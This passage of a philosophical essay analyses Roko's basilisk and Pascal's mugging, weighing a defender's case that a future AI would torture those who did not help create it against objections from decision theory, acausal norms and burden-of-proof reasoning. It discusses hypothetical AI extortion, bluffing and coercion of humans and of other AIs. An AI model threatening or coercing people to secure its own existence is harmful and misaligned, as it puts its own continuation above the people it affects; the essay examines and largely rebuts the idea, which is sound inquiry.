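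Dropping CEV avoids Yudkowsky's point about human values, but then it is less clear what the AI would gain from punishing anyone, since it would already exist by the time it could. The defender answers that the AI may care how many possible worlds contain an AI like it, and that a policy of punishment could increase that number. An AI could have such a goal, but the defender gives little reason to expect one to care about worlds it can't reach. At this point, premise 2 is therefore unsupported rather than false.

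The threat also depends on how much difference your help would make. If people are going to build the AI anyway, you can only bring it forward slightly, so the AI gains little by threatening you. If they would build it only because they were afraid of it, they can avoid the danger by not building it. One commenter similarly argued that for people to be trapped into competing to please a threatening AI, they would first have to coordinate on building that kind of AI rather than any other, which is a strange thing to agree on. The threat makes most sense when the AI's creation is uncertain and individual helpers matter a lot.

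The policy could even backfire. Gerard's remark about pitchforks is evidence against premise 2, because people who learn that an AI would torture them have a reason to stop anyone from building it. Roko, who may have been the first person to describe the threat, responded to it by opposing the AI.

The defender also considers the risk that friendly superintelligences would attack one that tortured people. If the AI would lose, on average, a millionth of the space within its reach this way, its policy would have to increase its share of possible worlds by at least that much to make up for the loss. The defender thinks such an increase is quite plausible, but there is no evidence for any particular figure for the loss or the gain.

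### Why carry out the threat?

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky about the basilisk. He says the "most blatant obstacle" to it is that a future agent would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, since it would be spending resources on punishing people for choices they had already made.

Like the letter-writer's cost of ruining you, this is evidence against premise 3. The letter-writer could solve his problem by making a deposit in advance, but the basilisk can't, because it doesn't exist when you make your choice. Its builders could commit it in advance to punishing people, but then we would need to know why they would want to.

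Yudkowsky doesn't think the objection is decisive. The objection works under CDT, but CDT also implies that you should defect against your own copy, which many people find hard to accept. Most theories that allow the copies to cooperate can also give an agent a reason to carry out a threat after the fact. How much the objection lowers the probability of premise 3 therefore depends on how likely a powerful AI is to follow one of these theories.

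Could an AI that started out with CDT switch to one of them? A LessWrong user called Tailcalled argued that it would have an incentive to, but only for deals that start after the switch. If other agents are going to predict what you do, you can cause them to make better predictions by changing how you decide. But an AI that changes itself in 2050 can't cause anyone to have made a different prediction in 2026, so under CDT it has no reason to punish the people of 2026. The defender replied that an AI might have learned about TDT before it became superintelligent. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it, and I think that answer is right as far as it goes: 

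the defender has shown that an AI could end up punishing people for choices made before it existed, but not that it is likely to.

Even an AI that follows TDT or UDT could bluff instead. Yudkowsky points out that it would much prefer you to believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out. Suppose Bob gains 50 if Alice helps and loses 5 if he punishes her. If he really would punish her for refusing, his expected gain is 50 times the chance that she helps, minus 5 times the chance that she refuses. If he is bluffing, he doesn't lose the 5 when she refuses.

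| Chance that Alice helps if Bob would punish | Chance that she helps if he is bluffing | Bob's gain from punishing | Bob's gain from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

In the first row, Alice has read Bob's code and can tell exactly what he will do, so he has to be willing to punish her. In the last row, she can't tell a real threat from a bluff, so Bob does better by bluffing, even if punishing her would take almost no resources.

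A reader of Raemon's post asked why the AI wouldn't torture people if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. This is a good reply when punishing lowers the AI's payoff only slightly. If punishing Alice lowered Bob's payoff by only 0.001, and she had a 0.1 chance of helping a bluffer, he would do better to punish her as long as this raised her chance of helping by about two in 100,000. The defender suggests that the AI could reduce its loss by punishing in only a small fraction of possible worlds. That would also weaken the threat, unless the punishment became more severe to compensate.

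However few resources punishment takes, it is worthwhile only if people are at least slightly more likely to help an AI that would really carry it out than one that is bluffing. Whether this is true depends on premise 4.

### Can anyone model it?

Yudkowsky said in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knows enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating one in enough detail to make a specific deal with it, and that such a simulation might take a brain the size of a planet.

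This objection is more damaging than a complaint about missing evidence, because premise 4 is a claim about what people can know. If nobody has the knowledge it requires, the premise is false, not just unsupported. Ignorance about the threatener doesn't protect you from most threats, since a robber can shoot you whether or not you understand him. But it does protect you from the basilisk, because an AI has no reason to carry out a threat if your behaviour doesn't depend on whether it would.

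The defender replies that you only need to understand the small part of the AI's mind that decides whether to punish you, and that the argument for punishing you is simple enough for a person to follow. In the earlier discussion, the same user compared this to chess, where you can't predict a program's moves but can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn.

This reply somewhat weakens the claim that you need a complete simulation, since we might be able to predict, for example, that many AIs would want resources. But we know that queens are valuable because we know the rules of chess and have seen millions of games, and as another commenter said, we have no comparable theory or experience of acausal trade. You also can't tell whether a particular AI would punish people or bluff just from knowing a simple argument for punishing them. A person who reads the argument today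 has the same thoughts whether the AI that eventually exists is a punisher or a bluffer, unless something about that AI has shaped those thoughts. The source code shapes Alice's thoughts in this way, but the defender doesn't identify anything that would shape ours.

The two calculators agree because both are working out the same sum. The defender could say that the AI's decision and yours are likewise conclusions of the same abstract argument, but a person wondering whether to be afraid and a superintelligence deciding how to use its resources are working on different problems, with very different information. They might share some reasoning, but the defender needs to show that they do.

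The objection is good evidence against premise 4, but it doesn't reduce the premise's probability to zero. One commenter recalled an earlier argument in which somebody asked whether the chance that punishment would be worthwhile could really be below 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory (FDT) with Yudkowsky, had answered, "Flatly: yes." No calculation accompanies this answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify so exact a level of confidence about a subject with so little theory.

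### Is helping better than refusing?

When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post in 2010, he said an obvious solution was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. If the AI can predict that you will ignore its threat, it gains nothing by threatening you. This is evidence against premise 5, but as we saw with mechanical blackmail, ignoring threats prevents them only if the AI responds to your policy.

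Yudkowsky later described a way to deal with people who commit themselves to unreasonable demands. Suppose you and someone else have to agree on how to divide $10, or you both get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. Under his approach, you accept the $6 demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. Their expected gain is then slightly below 6 × 5/6 = $5, so they do no better than if they had demanded $5. However, you both get nothing about one time in six.

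Yudkowsky was writing about commitment races in general, but we can extend his rule to the basilisk. The rule is to agree to a demand for an amount d with a probability just below (fair share)/d. If a blackmailer's fair share is zero, you should never agree. Yudkowsky expects the reasoning to generalise but doesn't prove it.

Nobody has proved that agents following TDT or UDT would refuse blackmail in general, or that they would give in to it. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2010 that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. People therefore claim too much when they say that decision theory has refuted the basilisk, or that anyone who accepts these theories has to obey it.

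A different objection is that other possible agents would make the opposite demand. In the discussion on LessWrong, a user called Interstice imagined an AI that hates the basilisk and tortures anyone who helped create it. If p is the probability that the basilisk will punish you for refusing, q is the probability that its rival will punish you for helping, both punishments have size H, and helping costs c, then helping is better only if

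(p − q) × H > c

If H is 10¹² and c is 1,000, p has to exceed q by more than one in a billion before you should help. If q is greater than p, you should refuse even if c is zero.

Some commenters thought the two probabilities cancel out, or that there are so many possible agents that each one deserves almost no attention. One put the number of possibilities at 10¹⁰⁰ or more. The defender is right to reject this reasoning, because it assumes all the possibilities are about equally likely. An AI that people build on Earth in the next few decades is more likely to care about us than an arbitrary being is. For this reason the defender also denies that the basilisk is just another Pascal's mugging.

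The defender then argues that an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, so p is probably greater than q. Interstice's reply is more convincing. Many different AIs might want to exist, and making one more likely makes others less likely. Even if you were sure that each would punish people who didn't help it, you wouldn't know which one to help. The defender suggests that they might all cooperate against humans, but their goals could differ from one another as much as they differ from ours. Interstice also points out that if you are known to give in to threats, more agents have a reason to threaten you, including rivals of the one you obeyed.

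This objection rests on a lack of evidence about which demands to expect, and that lack doesn't show that q equals p. But premise 5 is a claim about which response is better, so someone who can't tell whether p − q is positive or negative has no adequate reason to accept it.

People who accept all of this can still disagree enormously about the probabilities. One commenter listed five things that would have to be true for a dead person to be at risk:

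- Enough information about your brain survives for the AI to recreate you.
- The AI thinks this is worth doing.
- It would rather torture you than use the simulation for something else.
- It has some motive for punishing a person who can no longer affect anything.
- No other powerful agent stops it.

The commenter put the total probability at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100, which is the figure you get if each condition has an independent probability of one in 100. The defender thought that the difference your choice makes was almost certainly above one in 1,000. He or she also replied that the AI wouldn't need an exact copy of you, only a simulation that couldn't tell it was one, which weakens the first condition but leaves the others. Neither estimate comes from data. If helping makes you worse off by 1,000 units, the defender's estimate implies that helping is worthwhile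 when the threatened harm is above 1 million units, and the commenter's implies the same above 10 trillion. Someone who imagines torture lasting for millennia may not be reassured even by the commenter's estimate.

### Norms among distant agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on a single threatening agent. In an essay that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes, he argues that if distant civilisations can influence each other by reasoning, there are probably many of them, and each would do better to work out what most of the others value than to make separate deals. They could also agree on norms and refuse to trade with anyone who broke them. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships.

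Critch also denies that these civilisations would need to simulate each other. If A simulates B, and B is simulating A, the simulations could go on forever. A proof can avoid this. He cites Payor's lemma, a short result in logic. Let x be the statement that the agents support some norm, and suppose they are set up so that they will support it if they can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". The proof that they will support the norm takes six steps:

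1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" is also true.
2. So if x is provable, "if x is provable, then x is true" is provable too.
3. By assumption, if "if x is provable, then x is true" is provable, x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true.
5. Step 4 now has a proof, so it is provable.
6. From steps 3 and 5, x is true.

The agents can therefore agree without an endless chain of simulations. But the lemma works for any x, including a norm that lets powerful agents threaten weak ones, so it shows how agents might settle on a norm but not which one they would choose. To explain which norm they would choose, Critch relies on the idea that reflective beings would converge on simple, broadly agreeable principles. He thinks human moral philosophy is an early attempt to find them.

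If powerful agents enforce norms against extortion, premise 2 is less likely to be true, because enforcement would give an agent another reason not to adopt a policy of punishment. The defender accepts that this is one of the better objections but replies that the norms might not protect us. Humans have norms against killing each other but still kill animals in large numbers, partly because animals can't take part in making the rules. Superintelligences might treat us the same way. The analogy is fair, and Critch's argument doesn't rule out this possibility. Raemon also says the topic isn't settled and humans probably can't participate in such a society yet.

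Acausal norms might not even favour refusing. A reader of Critch's essay *acausal normalcy* noted that if powerful beings value self-preservation, it may be best to help them come into existence, "but which ones?" This is the same problem Interstice raised. The possibility of such norms is a reason to doubt premise 2, but a weak one until someone can say what the norms are and whom they cover.

### Extortion between AIs

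The best objection to the basilisk is that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough, but this limitation may not protect other AIs. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen once advanced AIs exist. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, since he describes his own aims by quoting Dai's *Beyond astronomical waste* (2018).

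Two AIs might be able to read each other's code, as Alice reads Bob's, and Yudkowsky allowed in his 2014 statement that two AIs that knew each other well enough could cooperate with confidence. The same knowledge would let one AI tell whether the other's threat was a bluff. Premise 4 could then be true, and an AI with a poorly chosen decision theory might give in to threats that a person can safely ignore.

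Dai thinks that to understand this fully, we would have to solve philosophical problems that we probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligence. He therefore wants AIs to be good at philosophy as well as to share our values, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* explains that he is so cautious about such questions because we don't seem able to detect our mistakes by experiment.

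## Doubt about the argument itself, and the burden of proof

The objections to Pascal's mugging and Roko's basilisk may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. You might also find no error in an argument for paying someone who threatens you, and still feel sure that paying would be foolish. Either way, you have to decide how far to trust an argument, including your own.

### The chance that a calculation is wrong

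Suppose a careful report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that you shouldn't simply adopt this figure, because it is only the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability you want is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

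Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it did. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

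The chance that the report contains a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw could be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb, tested in 1954, had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

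If the report's figure is already close to zero, a mistake could have made it much too low but only slightly too high. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. If your only information about an election is a model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, your own confidence should be lower than that, because a bug in the model would take you back towards the 50% you started with.

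He contrasts this with a lottery that has a billion players, including one called Bob. You may have misunderstood how the lottery works, but you have no reason to think that a mistake would favour Bob, so his chance of winning stays at one in a billion. The effect of doubt about an argument on your estimate therefore depends on what you would believe without the argument.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some people feared that the RHIC would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The standard reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. A 1999 analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹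 for each year of operation.

That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got an even lower figure, below 10⁻¹² a year, but by then the RHIC had been running for five years with a flawed safety report.

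The main worry about the LHC was black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano answered it with three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Several theories imply that any black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

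According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimated probability.

Ord and colleagues accept that three arguments are much better than one, but still find the safety case incomplete. The destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows, would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say we have very little idea what this chance is, so nobody should assume it is that low without an argument. They conclude that the safety report should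 not be the final word, but do not claim that the collider was likely to destroy anything.

### How the mugging restarts

Now suppose you have a refutation of the mugger's argument. You are 99.9% sure that it is sound, and if it is, the probability of the threatened harm is 10⁻²⁰. If it is flawed, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁹

Almost all of this comes from the 0.1% chance that you are wrong. If the mugger wants 50, that chance is enough to make paying the better choice:

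| Threatened loss | Expected loss if the refutation is certain | Expected loss with 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 100,000,000,000 |

The mugger only has to get you to admit that your refutation might have a flaw, without finding one himself. You could look for a second, independent refutation. If it is also 99.9% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total falls to about 10⁻¹². The mugger can make up for that by adding three zeros to his threat.

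The weak point in this reasoning is the figure of 10⁻⁶, which is supposed to be the probability of the harm if your refutation is flawed. A flaw in one refutation is not evidence for the mugger's story. As with Bob's lottery ticket, it only returns you to what you would have believed without the refutation. If that probability was 10⁻¹⁹, because the story was already so far-fetched, then 0.1% doubt about the refutation leaves the overall probability at almost exactly 10⁻²⁰. So the mugger still has to explain why your starting probability should have been as high as one in a million.

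This helps, but it isn't a complete answer, because whatever argument you have for starting at 10⁻¹⁹ might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can fully allow for the possibility of its own failure. Anders Sandberg, one of the three, wrote on his blog in October 2008 that when the stakes are high enough for ridiculously low probabilities to matter, the set of barely possible risks is so large and fuzzy that we have no rational way of telling which ones we can ignore.

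Changing the decision rule doesn't remove the doubt either. Someone who treats probabilities below 10⁻⁶ as zero can ignore a total probability of 10⁻⁹, but may be only 99.9% sure that this rule is right. If he compares it with the rule that has no threshold by multiplying his confidence in each rule by the stakes under that rule, the one without a threshold will win whenever the mugger names a big enough number. He can fairly reply that this comparison just applies premise 4 of the threat argument again (that you ought to choose the act with the greatest expected utility), which he has already rejected.

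### Doubting the threat argument too

The argument for paying is as fallible as its refutation. The expected loss of 1,000 from refusing assumes that the argument is sound. If you think there is only a 1% chance that it is, and that paying is otherwise pointless, the expected benefit of paying falls from 1,000 to 10, which is less than the 50 you would pay. But this kind of doubt only divides the expected benefit by a fixed amount, so a larger threat can overcome it.

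Ord and colleagues found the same thing when they applied their method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value, the probability in their first example would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

Doubt weakens the threat argument more if paying might itself cause the catastrophe. The argument depends on how much more likely the harm is if you refuse than if you pay, and a flaw in your refutation might raise both probabilities equally. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous, and the expected losses balance.

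The collider case is different because physicists had described ways running it might destroy the Earth, and leaving it off carried no comparable danger. The mugger case is closer to the pencil case, because the mugger's word is the only reason to think that refusing is more dangerous than paying. But the stakes he claims are so large that even a tiny difference in the probabilities would matter.

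### Rejecting the conclusion first

The British philosopher G. E. Moore rejected arguments that we can't know whether the external world exists. He was more certain that he had hands than of the sceptics' premises, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, whether or not he could say which. You could answer the mugger in the same way, by reasoning that it would be absurd to pay and that the argument for paying is valid, so it must have a false premise.

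The logic of this reply is correct. The conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as the premises all being true together, so if you are 99% sure that you ought not to pay, you can be at most 1% sure that all four premises are true. But your doubts about the four premises must then add up to at least 99%, which means you can be no more than about 75% sure of at least one of them. It is inconsistent to be nearly certain of each premise and also nearly certain that the conclusion is false.

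The mugger might say that even a 1% chance that you ought to pay is enough, given what is at stake. If you doubt premise 4, you can refuse to multiply that chance by the stakes. If you instead doubt premise 3, which compares the expected loss with the cost, he can ask how you know that the probability is low enough. You can't infer from the absurdity of paying whether a probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

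Moore's reply is also only as strong as the grounds for the belief it defends. For more than 30 years, biologists thought that humans had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. A biologist who was certain of 48 could have told a colleague who counted 46 that there must be a mistake in the method. Moore had excellent grounds for believing that he had hands, but our confidence that nobody should pay the mugger comes partly from intuitions about numbers too large to imagine, and Beckstead and Thomas think those intuitions may mislead us.

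### Arguments you cannot judge

Alexander defends a more general caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revision of ancient history, which professional historians reject, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive. Their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that some arguments he found overwhelming had to be wrong.

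He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology said. He presents this as the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your original belief. He applies this caution mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but he has never met anyone who lives by it either.

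One objection is that a person who reasons like this will also ignore correct warnings, and Alexander largely concedes it. He thinks people without his caution are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he is glad some of them exist because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

Alexander's rule doesn't dismiss every warning. If astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth, you may be unable to check their calculations, but you can rely on their record and on rival teams' checks of the result. The rule misses warnings that an outsider gets right before the experts do. It is harder to apply to acausal extortion, which has no established body of experts with a record of correct predictions.

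Keeping your original belief is also different from acting as if the threat were impossible. Alexander says that he won't admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever stranger is right about the Bronze Age. That does no harm when little depends on the Bronze Age, but a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a small probability unchanged rather than reducing it to zero. If you gave the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻⁹ before he spoke, ignoring his eloquence leaves it at 10⁻⁹. A threatened loss of 10¹² then still gives an expected loss of 1,000, and he can raise that figure by threatening a larger loss.

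### Who has to prove what

When people can't settle whether a threat is real, they often argue about who has the burden of proof. This may mean the burden of persuading somebody, justifying a belief, or justifying an action.

Anyone who wants to change your mind has to give you reasons. If the mugger gives Pascal none, Pascal can remain unpersuaded, but the lack of reasons doesn't show that the mugger was lying.

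Whoever holds a belief has the burden of justifying it, even if they never mention it. This is the point of Russell's teapot, which nobody is entitled to believe in just because no telescope could disprove it. Someone who is almost certain that there is *no* teapot has to justify that belief too.

Sometimes you have to act before you know what to believe. In *On the Absence of Evidence*, a study of legal argument, Tuzet considers two claims about silicone breast implants. One is that they are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and the other is that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. Neither conclusion follows. If both did, the same lack of proof would show that implants are both safe and unsafe. But until there is proof either way, a regulator must allow them or ban them.

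Tuzet therefore distinguishes conclusions about what is plausibly true from conclusions about what we should *treat* as true. A criminal court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof treats him as innocent without having established that he is.

How much evidence you need before acting depends on the consequences of being wrong. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, states facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes rules like this partly to regulators having ignored early warnings about substances such as asbestos because nobody had yet proved that they caused disease.

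Principle 15 rules out only the bad argument that we should do nothing because we aren't certain. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* says it is hard not to see the principle as a truism. Expected utility reasoning leads to the same conclusion, since a probability of 0.001 was enough to justify paying the letter-writer. Principle 15 doesn't call for action on a threat for which there is no evidence at all.

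### Precaution against everything

Other versions of the precautionary principle are stronger. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson showed that these versions share a structure. Each specifies a kind of damage, how much we must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines the worst damage with the weakest requirement for knowledge. Under this principle, we must take precautions if an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe.

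Manson objects that the precautions might also cause a catastrophe, for all anyone knows. Suppose a country bans a pesticide because it might somehow wipe out humanity. The ban might instead lead to a famine, then a war, and then human extinction. Under the catastrophe principle, the country must then both ban the pesticide and not ban it. This is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager in another form. *Precautions & nature* likewise calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent.

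Manson's argument doesn't require the two catastrophes to be equally likely, unlike the claim that opposite possibilities cancel out. The catastrophe principle applies however unlikely a catastrophe is, so the conflict arises as long as both are possible.

The usual reply is to require some minimum of scientific support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals:

- Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only under certain conditions. One is that the threats are "realistic".
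- David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. To show that a threat is plausible, you need scientific arguments, such as its resemblance to known cases. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if it is almost certain not to happen.
- Daniel Steel says that a version of the principle must never recommend against the precaution that it recommends. You should relax the standard of evidence only as far as you can without producing such conflicts.

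The strange matter hypothesis would probably count as plausible in Resnik's sense, because it came from physicists' models of how matter behaves, but the mugger's claim to have powers from outside the Matrix would not.

Any such minimum creates what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. Requiring too little evidence brings back Manson's conflicts, while requiring too much stops the principle from applying to the uncertain dangers it was invented for. Steel's test gives a principled way to choose, but you have to apply it case by case. Letting the required evidence fall without limit as the threatened harm grows doesn't solve the problem either, because a mugger could then meet the standard by naming a larger harm.

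### Do extreme stakes shift the burden?

The LessWrong user who defended the basilisk in April 2026 argued that the burden of proof falls on people who deny the threat. The punishment would be so much worse than anything the user might lose by complying that demanding proof of safety seemed reasonable. The user found none of the objections decisive and noted that people who reject the basilisk disagree about why it fails. The user therefore treated the question as open and concluded that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would help speed up AI.

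Someone who defends the argument to persuade others still bears the burden of proof, because they are asking people to change what they do with their lives. The size of the threatened punishment is irrelevant to whether people should believe the threat is real, just as filling Russell's teapot with poison would make it more dangerous but no more likely to exist.

The lack of a single decisive objection matters less than the defender suggests, because several imperfect objections together can be stronger than one good one, as Giddings and Mangano's three arguments show. If four independent objections each had a 90% chance of defeating the threat, the chance that all four would fail would be one in 10,000. The real objections to the basilisk aren't fully independent, so the chance that they all fail would be higher than that. But disagreement about which objection is best isn't evidence that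 they all fail.

The claim is most persuasive as a claim about how to act. Higher stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worthwhile. In the earlier example with a punishment of 10¹², helping the basilisk was the better choice if the probability of punishment was just over one in a billion higher for refusing than for helping, and nobody could prove that the difference was smaller than that.

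But the same demand for proof applies to the basilisk's rival, the AI that tortures anyone who helped create the basilisk. Its punishment could be just as bad, and nobody can prove that it will never exist. If extreme stakes put the burden of proof on people who deny a threat, you must both help the basilisk and refuse to help it until someone rules out one of the two AIs. This is Manson's problem again, and a standard of evidence this low fails Steel's test.

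The defender also asks how you would feel if you had given the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, ignored it, and then were tortured. You would probably wish you had taken it more seriously. But someone who had obeyed the basilisk and was being tortured by its rival would have the opposite regret, and neither regret is evidence of which outcome is more likely. The defender could answer that the basilisk is more likely to exist than its rival, but would have to support that claim with evidence, however terrible the punishment would be.
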